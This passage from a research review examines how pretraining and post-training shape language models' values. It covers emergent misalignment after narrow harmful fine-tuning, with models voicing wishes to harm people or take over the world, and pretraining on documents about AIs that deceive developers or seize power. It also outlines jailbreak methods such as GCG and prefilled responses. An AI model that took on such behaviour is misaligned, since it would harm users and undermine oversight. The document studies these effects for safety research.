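Suppose the model starts by giving a 95% probability to a careful helper and 5% to a saboteur. A careful helper would write insecure code in response to an ordinary request 1% of the time, and a saboteur 50% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability of the saboteur rises to 72%. But if the user had asked for insecure code and both characters would provide it 90% of the time, the probability would stay at 5%. This could explain why models trained on the same insecure code don't become broadly misaligned when the training prompts ask for it. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably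 too strong, but they expect the general idea to predict much of what assistants do.

Persona vectors support the first half of this account, that pretraining produces the ingredients of many characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) also supports it, reporting that probes detect emotion as well in pretrained models as in instruction-tuned ones. Marks and colleagues also point out that sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually work on its post-trained version. But they caution that features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current tools would miss much of what post-training creates.

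The second half, that post-training works mainly by selection, has less support. Steering a post-trained model with a direction from pretraining shows that the direction still works, but post-training could have taught the model new values that use old features. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) suggests testing how much of an assistant's behaviour researchers can understand by examining the pretrained model. The persona selection model implies that they should be able to understand much of it this way, and its strongest form implies that they should be able to understand all of it.

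One of Marks and colleagues' experiments is hard to reconcile with a simple version of their account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose the Assistant's next task. Heads meant a dice problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, it favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the pretrained model was usually close to even. Post-training had therefore changed how the model writes the user's text as well as the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle how complete their account is.

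The account also doesn't specify which layers post-training changes, so it neither supports nor contradicts the late-layer claim.

### Which stage of post-training sets expressed values

If post-training selects a character, we can ask which stage makes the selection. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, tracked this in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue. A model's value on topic $T$ is its average probability of taking each stance $s$, and the drift between checkpoints $t$ and $t'$ is

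$$M_s(t,t')=v_{t'}(T)_s-v_t(T)_s$$

Supervised fine-tuning had rapid effects that depended on the data. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The shift was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Although neither dataset was designed to teach political views, the shifts match their contents. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

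Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimization then changed these values little or not at all. This finding holds for abortion but less well for other topics. On climate change, one common method (PPO) raised support by 0.20 and another (SimPO) raised it by 0.27. Both changes are larger than the change Alpaca produced on the topic of immigration.

The size of the effect depends on the preference data. In standard datasets, the chosen and rejected replies usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style. The researchers therefore built 9,453 pairs whose replies took opposite positions. When the chosen replies supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 0.53. When they opposed it, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO hardly changed the model's position in either case. SFT may therefore seem to set a model's values partly because the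 usual preference data does little to change them.

Larger models show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes an informal experiment in which the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On tests of alignment, refusals and cheating at coding tasks, they scored much like the released versions, which had further training. But examples in the SFT data don't fully explain a model's traits. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, removing examples of an unwanted trait from the data often failed to remove the trait.

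These results are compatible with the persona selection model but don't test it directly, because neither experiment varied pretraining. Minder and colleagues did vary it, and their models with and without moral reflections in pretraining scored similarly on tests of values until post-training.

For Olmo 3, the evidence about DPO seems to conflict. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* ranks 265 values in the 7-billion-parameter model after each training stage, using questions that force a choice between two values. Safety-related values rose during instruction SFT and fell during DPO, but persona vectors for evil also lost much of their effect during DPO.

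Both results could be right because they measure different things. DPO may have made the model more willing to answer risky requests but harder to steer into malice. The ranking also depends on refusals, because for some values the answer that counts as most favourable is consistently a refusal. A model that refuses less often therefore drops on all of those values. The researchers wrote a second set of questions to avoid refusals, but changes in the values still partly followed the same pattern.

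### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known evidence that a small amount of training can change a model's whole character. Models fine-tuned on insecure code have said in unrelated conversations that they want to harm people or take over the world. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice can have similar effects. According to the persona selection model, a malicious or reckless character is more likely to give such answers, so training on them makes the Assistant more like that character. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o in which one feature strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour. That feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

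Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this explanation. (This is a different Li from those in earlier sections.) They took instruction-tuned models and, before any harmful training, measured how far each test prompt was from the average prompt in the harmful dataset. If $a(x)$ is the model's activation for prompt $x$ and $\bar a$ is the average for the dataset, the distance is

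$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(a(x),\bar a\big)$$

The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. Still, the same calculation gave only about −0.07 before the harmful training.

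Datasets written as requests for advice caused much more misalignment than the same content rewritten as code. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions linked to misalignment from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

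When Li and colleagues instead used a prompt to make a model act evil, distance from the training data made no difference. This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to a single evil character that appears everywhere. It is weaker evidence against the persona selection model, in which training can make several characters more likely and different contexts can bring out different ones. But the persona selection model then has to predict which character will appear where, and so far distance from the training data predicts this better.

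What a model learned before harmful fine-tuning seems to influence the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before the harmful training to predict how aligned a model's answers to different questions would be afterwards. The activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation, whether they came from the pretrained model or the instruction-tuned one. Different harmful datasets also gave different results, so the model's starting point is only part of the explanation.

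*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) comes closer to a causal test by varying the pretraining data of small models that learn artificial tasks. On a hard task, models pretrained on more examples of the "misaligned" behaviour generalized it more widely after narrow fine-tuning, but the pretraining mix made no difference on an easy task. So a model may need pretraining on examples of a behaviour to generalize it later, but only if the behaviour is hard to learn.

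Emergent misalignment is also less consistent than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping fine-tuning early usually prevented it while keeping more than 90% of task performance. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately.

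Adding examples of well-behaved AI to pretraining has not so far prevented models from becoming misaligned when fine-tuned on harmful data. Tice and colleagues gave four models different mixtures of writing about AI in pretraining, then fine-tuned them on three harmful datasets. All four became misaligned on every dataset, including the model that had seen extra examples of well-behaved AI, and no mixture gave consistent protection. If the persona selection model is right, this may be because teaching a language model good characters doesn't remove the bad ones.

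## What changes when alignment data enters pretraining earlier

Premise 4 is that a network stores early data deeper in its structure. To test this, researchers would have to supply the same alignment data at different points in training, then find which layers it changed. Two studies from early 2026 come close to the first step. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) delayed safety data by different amounts and also examined three layers of the resulting models. Tice and colleagues supplied writing about well-behaved AI either throughout training or only near the end. Supplying data earlier gave better results on some measures and worse results on others, and in both studies the models differed in more than when they received the data.

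### Preferences and safety data in pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried teaching preferences to models of about 100 million parameters during pretraining. According to Sam and colleagues, these models produced less toxic text than models only fine-tuned to avoid it.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, extended the approach to harmful content in general. They argue that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining. They use another language model to rewrite many harmful documents rather than delete them, because a model that has never read about a danger may not recognize it. The rewritten versions keep the useful facts and explain why the behaviour is dangerous. The most harmful documents become conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and gets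 a refusal.

Another method marks harmful text with a special token that means "potentially unsafe content". The token has a 5% chance of appearing at each position in a harmful document, and the model learns to predict it like any other token. A generation method called SafeBeam uses these predictions to filter text as the model writes it. The model generates ten candidate continuations in parallel, and at intervals SafeBeam drops the five for which the model gives the highest probability that the warning token comes next.

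Standard decoding has no such check. As their standard method, Sam and colleagues use top-k sampling, which picks the next token at random from the ten most probable. Results from standard decoding therefore reflect what the model tends to write, while results from SafeBeam also depend on how well the model recognizes harm.

### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam and colleagues reused Maini and colleagues' data and varied only when it entered training. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. They introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens (120 billion) or after 60% (360 billion). Until then, each model trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe. A fourth model trained on filtered text throughout, without the safety data. They tested the full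 set of methods and a version without the warning tokens.

Each model went through three safety tests. The first came straight after pretraining, when the model had to continue the beginning of a harmful request. The second came after instruction tuning, which included some refusals, and used four standard collections of harmful requests. The third came after one pass of training on grade-school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A separate test used GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a particular model comply.

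| Test | Safest start, standard decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on maths | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under standard decoding, the model trained only on filtered text was the least safe after pretraining. The other comparisons depend on the decoding method. With SafeBeam, the model that started alignment training immediately was the safest, probably because it had the most training in predicting the warning token. But the models that started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were more resistant to GCG attacks.

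Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from absorbing general, harmless text before it meets the safety data, but they didn't test this explanation. Their descriptions of the results for standard decoding also differ slightly. In the abstract they favour a start between 20% and 60%, with the clearest benefits after harmless fine-tuning. For the maths test itself they name 20%, and in the conclusion they recommend 0% or 20%. Together, these descriptions show at most that waiting until 60% is probably too late for a model that will go through more fine-tuning.

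*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* cites the study as showing that safety interventions have more impact the earlier they begin. This holds for most of the SafeBeam tests but not for standard decoding, which is how people ordinarily use language models.

Models given alignment data early in pretraining complied with slightly more harmless requests under standard decoding. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more of these requests, but their answers were more helpful.

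### Safe and harmful text at three depths

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate safe from harmful web text, using activations at the last token of each text. Little other evidence connects the timing of safety data with depth in the network. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful text a higher harm score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

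In the final layer, safe and harmful text were easiest to separate in the models that had received safety data from the start. The effect was slight without warning tokens and much larger with them. The first layer and the 13th, in the middle of the network, showed a similar trend, but with less separation overall than the final layer.

Sam and colleagues found a similar trend at all three depths they probed, so the probe results don't show that early data is stored at a particular depth. If it went mainly into the early and middle layers, as in premise 4, we might expect an early start to make the biggest difference there, but they don't report this.

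The first-layer result is still informative because the first layer, unlike the 13th and final layers, can receive differences only from the token embedding. Introducing alignment data early therefore does seem to change the bottom of the network. But a first-layer probe may mostly be detecting violent or obscene vocabulary, and the models with an earlier start were also trained on more text of that kind.

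Here too, the model that best recognized harm was usually not the best at avoiding it. The model that received alignment data from the start of pretraining (0%) separated harmful from safe text most cleanly, but under standard decoding, the models that started at 20% or 60% usually wrote safer text.

### Writing about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues experimented with alignment data meant to change how a model predicts an AI system will behave, rather than to teach it to handle harmful text. Much of what people write about AI describes systems that deceive their developers or seize power. A model that learns from this writing might act the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI, an effect the researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

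They measured this with 4,174 questions that each offer a choice between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can build either a system that adopts the developers' goals or one that keeps the model's own values and only appears to comply. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety.

The researchers then had several language models write about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which an AI faces similar situations. The AI chooses the aligned action in one version of the documents and the misaligned action in the other. The documents take the form of research papers, news reports, stories and lectures. They cover 2,671 questions based on articles, with an average of nearly 3,000 aligned documents per question. No documents cover the other 1,503 questions, which are based on textbooks.

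Adding the aligned documents to pretraining and midtraining, at about 1% of the text, reduced the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the article questions. On the textbook questions they fell from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't just memorized answers. Removing AI-related text from the training data reduced misaligned choices on the article questions only to 31%.

A model that chose at random between the two options in each question would score 50%, so the original 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned. The fall to 9% is a clear change in behaviour, but perhaps a narrow one, because the aligned documents barely affected general personality traits such as agreeableness. In a separate test, the researchers added long stories about kind and loyal AI companions during midtraining. These reduced misaligned choices much less than documents about the tested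 situations did, though the amounts of text also differed. A model can apparently learn what an AI should do in one kind of dilemma without much change to its character elsewhere.

### Throughout training or only at the end

Tice and colleagues compared three ways of timing when the documents were added. The first spread them through pretraining and midtraining, and the second added them only in midtraining. The third trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from repeated midtraining text. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions. The post-trained models had no system prompt, the background instruction that tells an assistant how to behave.

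| Synthetic documents | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AI, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
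| Misaligned AI, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, data added later had more effect, whether it reduced misaligned choices or increased them. Depending on their content, documents added at the very end almost eliminated misaligned choices or raised them to nearly three-quarters of all choices. This took about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding it throughout training.

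Post-training changed the order of the models that had received aligned documents. The one that had received them throughout did best, at 13.2%, followed by the one that had received them only at the end, at 15.2%. The standard errors across prompt wordings are 1.5 and 0.7 points, so the 2-point gap could easily come from the wording. When a system prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9.3% and 9.4%.

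The midtraining-only model kept less of its advantage. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence on whether such effects survive post-training as mixed.

Post-training undid more of the late effects than of the early ones. The fairest comparison uses the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", because the base models' prompt also called them an AI. With that prompt, misaligned choices rose by about 3 points for the model with aligned documents throughout, by 14 for the midtraining-only model and by 13 or 14 for the model that received them last. This is some evidence that the effects of early data last better. However, if post-training moves every model towards a similar rate, a model that starts at 0.9% would probably rise more than one that starts at 9.2%, regardless of when it saw the aligned documents. Tice and colleagues think post-training raised the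 rates because its safety examples concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and not deception or power-seeking by the AI.

A model that read the misaligned documents throughout training made fewer misaligned choices after post-training (26.9%) than a model that had never seen any (34.9%). The same documents made the final model worse when they came only at the end. These results are surprising if early data simply lasts better, because early exposure to misaligned AI should then have done the most lasting damage.

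Some models received synthetic documents throughout training, and others received them only in midtraining. Both had the same synthetic data in midtraining, so the main planned difference is 5 billion extra synthetic tokens in pretraining. Compared with the midtraining-only models, misalignment after post-training was 11 points lower with the extra aligned documents and 18 points lower with the extra misaligned ones. Early exposure to documents about AI dilemmas may therefore have helped regardless of what the AI in them chose. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier for post-training to target, as earlier research on toxic text had found. On this account, early data gives the model a clearer representation of aligned and misaligned behaviour, and later training determines which one it favours.

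### What differs besides timing

Neither experiment changes timing and nothing else.

| Possible confound | Sam and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | The period with safety data lasts 600, 480, 240 or 0 billion tokens | 5.5 billion synthetic tokens throughout, or 0.5 billion late |
| Concentration | Same data sources whenever they start | About 1% of the text, but 50% in the stage after midtraining |
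| Recency | All models that get safety data receive it until pretraining ends | Only the models trained after midtraining get a concentrated dose last |
| Learning rate | Later starts miss the earlier part of the schedule | Lower on average in the late stages |
| Exposure to harmful text | Filtered text first, then rewritten or marked harmful text | The aligned documents often describe the misaligned option too |
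| Training runs | Apparently one pretraining run for each version | One run for each version |

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that their models were trained on different amounts of safety data. The model that started on this data immediately had the most training with the warning token, which could fully explain why it did best with SafeBeam and why its activations separated harmful text most cleanly. But more data can't easily explain why the models that started later, and so had less of it, wrote safer text under standard decoding.

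The learning rate makes the difference in amount larger in Tice and colleagues' experiment. A rough way to combine the two is to weight the alignment tokens $n_t$ at each training step by the learning rate $\eta_t$ at that step:

$$D=\sum_t \eta_t\,n_t$$

The learning rate fell along a cosine curve in every stage, so its average was about halfway between the highest and lowest values. That gives $1.56\times10^{-4}$ for pretraining, and $1.13\times10^{-4}$ for both midtraining and the extra stage, where the rate rose again before falling to zero. By this measure, the models with documents throughout received about 15 times the dose of those that received them only late. The late documents still had a larger effect on the base models. (The measure is crude, because a model learns less from the thousandth document on a topic than from the first.)

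Recency is the obvious explanation for that larger effect, and it is hard to separate from timing. Suppose alignment data arrives in a block of length $b$ that begins after $s$ tokens of training, and training ends after $T$ tokens. The gap between the last alignment data and the end is

$$g=T-s-b$$

With $T$ and $b$ fixed, starting 100 billion tokens earlier always makes the gap 100 billion tokens longer. To separate the effect of an earlier start from that of a longer gap, researchers could stop some runs earlier, so that an early block and a late block have the same gap, or give every model the same final dose of alignment data. Sam and colleagues' design resembles the second option, since all three models with safety data were still receiving it when pretraining ended, so their comparison is less vulnerable to recency effects than Tice and colleagues' comparison with the extra stage.

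The recency of alignment data may also affect resistance to jailbreaks. In a token-matched comparison of early and late data, Minder and colleagues found that models trained on moral reflections during midtraining resisted typical jailbreaks better than models trained on them only during pretraining. They suggest that recent exposure strengthened the refusals the models later learned in post-training, and that the falling learning rate may have contributed.

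The extra stage's data was also more concentrated, with documents about AI dilemmas making up half of its text, compared with about 1% in midtraining. The two stages had the same number of synthetic tokens and nearly the same average learning rate, so the difference between 6.0% and 0.9% in the base models could come from the concentration, the recency or both.

Exposure to harmful text is the least obvious confound. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, a later start also meant a longer period without any text about harmful subjects, which seems to have affected the models' knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model with an immediate start scored 12.7%, compared with 10.0% for the 20% start, 5.8% for the 60% start and 6.0% for the model trained only on filtered text. Average scores over seven capability tests varied much less, from 35.6% to 37.2%. The models compared for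 safety therefore differed in knowledge, and a model with less knowledge might produce less harmful text for that reason alone.

How developers treat harmful text can also matter a great deal when the timing stays the same. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li (not one of those in earlier sections), Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on an artificial world of drugs and their effects. The models could say what a drug does, including its side effects, but had to refuse to name a drug that would cause a given harm. The researchers then attacked each model in two ways, by writing the start of its response and by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

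| Pretraining data | Success when the attacker starts the response | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful examples rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful examples removed, regular safety judgements added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Even with no harmful examples in the data, a model could work out which drug causes heart failure by reversing the harmless fact that the drug has that side effect. Removing every mention of harmful effects cut the success rate of both kinds of attack to nearly zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from about 73% to 54%. With the safety judgements, which are short labels after each passage marking it as safe or unsafe, accuracy was 75%.

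Each of these models was trained on its own version of the data from the start, so the timing of the data doesn't explain the differences between them. A study that finds early safety data ineffective might just have used the wrong kind. Li and colleagues also added the same sort of judgements to the post-training data, so their success doesn't show what early data can do by itself.

Pretraining is too expensive for most researchers to repeat. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one model at about $35,000 and trained each version once, so their error bars cover different wordings of the prompt, not different training runs. Sam and colleagues' error bars come from five repetitions, but these also appear to repeat only the text sampling and probe training, not the pretraining.

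Tice and colleagues' comparison has another weakness. The midtraining-only models and the models trained after midtraining started from an earlier project's checkpoint, while the models with documents throughout came from new pretraining runs. That difference might partly explain the surprising benefit of early misaligned documents. In a parallel set of models pretrained on text without AI-related writing, the ranking of these approaches also varied with the system prompt. With no system prompt, aligned documents after midtraining gave the lowest rate of misaligned choices, at 11.9%, compared with 15.6% for documents throughout. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, documents throughout did better, at 7.3% compared with 12.4%.

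### What the comparisons show about timing alone

Sam and colleagues' results are good evidence against a general rule that safety data should come as early as possible. The model that started on safety data immediately saw more of it and had longer to learn from it, but still usually did worse under standard decoding. The study can't show that 20% is the right time to start, because the model that started then also spent its first 120 billion tokens on filtered text, and the researchers didn't try a 20% start without the filtering.

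The firmest conclusion from Tice and colleagues is that a developer can greatly change a finished base model's choices on these questions by training it further on half a billion synthetic tokens, without pretraining from scratch. Much of the effect remains after SFT and DPO. Their results don't establish whether the same tokens would have helped more at the beginning of pretraining, because no model received them only then.

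The experiment also provides little evidence about depth, because Tice and colleagues tested only behaviour. But they have released the models, so other researchers could apply Sam and colleagues' probes at every layer. The models that received documents after midtraining would be especially useful, because the matching base model from just before the documents were added is also available. Comparing the two would show which layers changed when a model learned to choose differently, though some of the change would come from the midtraining text repeated in that stage.

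## Whether early alignment data survives later training

After a developer aligns a model, someone will usually train it further to add skills or adapt it to a customer's needs. Durability, the second property in premise 5, is how much of the aligned behaviour remains after that training. Performance right after alignment training can be a poor guide to durability. For example, Tice and colleagues' late documents had the largest effect at first but lost more of it in post-training.

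Suppose a model's loss on some data is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{im}}$ immediately after it learns from them, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ret}}$ after it trains on something else. The amount it has forgotten is

$$\Delta=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ret}}-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{im}}$$

A small $\Delta$ doesn't prove durability, because the model may not have learned anything it could forget. A low $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ret}}$ could also mean that the later training was too weak to teach the model anything. A fair test compares $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ret}}$ between models that have learned the new material equally well.

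### Mixing post-training data into pretraining

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues ran such a test in three stages. They first pretrained models on web text, using about 10 billion tokens for models with 135 million parameters and 20 billion for models with 1 billion. They then taught each model a target skill, using either music texts or FLAN, a set of instruction-following examples. Finally, they imitated a customer adapting the finished model by training it on chemistry texts or on whichever of the two second-stage datasets they had not already used for that model.

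For some models, the researchers mixed a fraction $\lambda$ of the second-stage data into pretraining. At $\lambda=1$, which is one full pass through these data, they made up only about 3% of the smaller models' pretraining text.

In the first experiment, every model trained on music in the second stage until it stopped improving. By then, the models' loss on music hardly depended on $\lambda$. But the models that had seen more music in pretraining forgot less of it after training on chemistry. A developer who compared the models at the end of post-training would have seen no reason to prefer early exposure.

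The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues fixed the total at one pass and varied how much of it came in pretraining. Moving data earlier gave a higher loss on music right after the second stage, but a lower one after the chemistry training. Recency can't explain this benefit, because the models with more early exposure had seen less music just before they started on chemistry. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. However, they also describe the retained loss as improving consistently as the early share rose, which would favour putting nearly all the music in pretraining, so the exact optimum is unclear.

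A lower learning rate in the third stage reduces forgetting but also reduces learning, so the researchers tried many rates and compared the best trade-offs. Early exposure improved the trade-off in all four combinations of datasets at 135 million parameters. At 1 billion, it helped models that had learned music but didn't noticeably help models retain FLAN while learning a new task. It did help with Tülu 3, a newer instruction collection that includes some safety examples. Tülu 3 is the closest the study comes to alignment data, but the researchers measured average loss on the whole collection, so the result doesn't show whether safe behaviour lasted.

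They also looked for the effect in a larger public model by fine-tuning the SFT version of OLMo 2 7B on chemistry. It forgot less of the SFT examples that the pretrained model had already predicted well. Among examples that the SFT version had predicted equally well, it forgot about a quarter as much of these familiar ones as of the others. This is only a correlation, and the familiar examples may just resemble ordinary text that later training is less likely to disturb.

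Developers can also make skills last longer without moving data to a different stage of training. When Feng and colleagues used dropout in the second stage, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, retention improved at both model sizes. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports 31% less forgetting of general abilities after fine-tuning on mathematics when midtraining used a method that makes models less sensitive to changes in their weights.

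### Why early exposure might protect a skill

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a network of two linear layers, $\theta=W_1W_2$. Each stage of training asks the network to reproduce a different matrix, which they break down into independent features with a strength $\sigma$ for each. They assume three kinds of feature:

| Feature | Pretraining | Post-training | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
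| Invariant | Same strength | Same strength | Same strength |
| Inconsistent | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |
| Specialized | Inputs never activate it | Strength $\beta$ | Inputs never activate it |

Like the network that Springer and colleagues analysed, this one learns its strongest features first. It can't learn the specialized feature from ordinary pretraining, because nothing in the data activates that feature. If a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining data comes from the post-training task, the specialized feature has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$. The network can then learn it early if $\alpha\beta$ exceeds the strength of the inconsistent feature.

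In this model, post-training can strengthen a feature but can't create one. The network represents a feature as a product $ab$, with one weight from each layer. For a target of $\beta$, the loss is $(ab-\beta)^2$ and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=2(ab-\beta)\,b,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=2(ab-\beta)\,a$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, both slopes are also zero, and neither weight ever changes. A network without early exposure can therefore improve at the post-training task only by changing the inconsistent feature, and later fine-tuning reverses that change. Fine-tuning does not change the specialized feature, because the later data never activate it.

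Suppose the inconsistent feature should have a strength of 2 in post-training and 0.1 in the other stages, and that $\beta=3$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the specialized feature has an effective strength of 0.3 in pretraining, just above the inconsistent feature's 0.29. If pretraining stops after the network has learned one of the two, the results are:

| Network | Learned in pretraining | Loss after post-training | Loss after later fine-tuning |
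|---|---|---|---|
| No early exposure | Inconsistent feature | $3^2=9$ | $3^2+1.9^2=12.61$ |
| Early exposure | Specialized feature | $2^2=4$ | $2^2=4$ |

With longer pretraining, the second network would learn both features. Its loss would then rise from 0 to 3.61, so it would forget as much as the first network but end with a much lower loss.

Two assumptions in the formal version of the argument contradict each other. The first makes the specialized feature stronger than the inconsistent one in the mixed data. The second makes $\beta$ less than half the amount by which the inconsistent feature's strength changes between tasks. But the inconsistent feature's strength in the mixed data is at least $\alpha$ times that amount, which is more than $2\alpha\beta$, so the two assumptions can't both hold. The main conclusion doesn't need the second assumption, and the example above doesn't use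 it.

In the model, the effects of early data should last when later training doesn't activate the features that the early data built. Depth doesn't explain this protection, because every feature uses both layers. Training on chemistry texts may leave musical knowledge intact, but harmful fine-tuning would probably activate the same features that a language model uses to refuse harmful requests.

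The results for alignment data are mixed even when the later training is harmless. Minder and colleagues report that models given moral reflections from the start of pretraining kept their advantage on tests of values after training on chemistry, but did not clearly lose less of their jailbreak resistance than the comparison models.

### Small datasets and repeated exposure

How early a developer should introduce data also depends on how much of it there is. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from a collection of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. They then fine-tuned each model on the same collection and measured how well it learned the subject and how much general knowledge it lost. The experiment did not test durability in Feng and colleagues' sense, because no third stage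 of training followed.

Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The models also lost less general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they started closer to the target and needed less adjustment. Without early exposure, mixing general text into the fine-tuning data did not close the gap.

The benefit was larger for data unlike the rest of the pretraining data. In a test of English-to-Japanese translation, early exposure to translated sentences lowered the loss by about 2% when 10% of the ordinary pretraining text was Japanese, and by about 5% when only 0.1% was. By analogy, early documents about how an AI should behave might help more than early documents about everyday morality, which web text already covers at length.

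These collections had about 300 million tokens each. With only 30 million tokens of music, Baek and colleagues got a better result by adding the music as 1% of the last 20 billion tokens than by mixing it in from the beginning. The late version used 200 million tokens of music, or about seven passes through the collection. One of the early versions they tried, with a 0.1% share throughout pretraining, used the same amount, so the late version's advantage doesn't depend on training on more music. With 3 million tokens, the model overfitted even when the music was added late.

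If alignment data behave similarly, a developer with a short statement of principles and a few thousand examples might do better to use them late in training. Tice and colleagues avoided this problem by generating billions of tokens of synthetic documents.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that alignment is fragile because pretraining uses much more data than alignment training. They call the tendency of aligned models to revert towards their pretraining behaviour "elasticity". It has two parts: pretrained models resist alignment, and aligned models rebound when someone trains them in the opposite direction.

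They treat a language model as a text compressor. A token that the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/16 takes 4. Training a model to predict a dataset therefore also trains it to compress that dataset. A model with limited capacity has to compromise between datasets, and the compromise that uses the fewest bits favours the largest dataset, because a small loss of efficiency there wastes more bits than a large loss on a small dataset.

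Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small amount of new data, and let $\gamma_i$ measure how poorly the model compresses $D_i$. Ji and colleagues derive

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},\quad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". As the model trains on new data, its fit to the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, $k$ is about 1,700 if $D_2$ is its SFT data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the weaker spring stretches more, just as the fit to the smaller dataset worsens more.

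The theorem assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together, so their order makes no difference. If real training worked this way, a billion tokens of alignment data would last equally well whether they came first or last. Elasticity therefore supports using more alignment data, which is easier in pretraining, but it doesn't support using the same data earlier.

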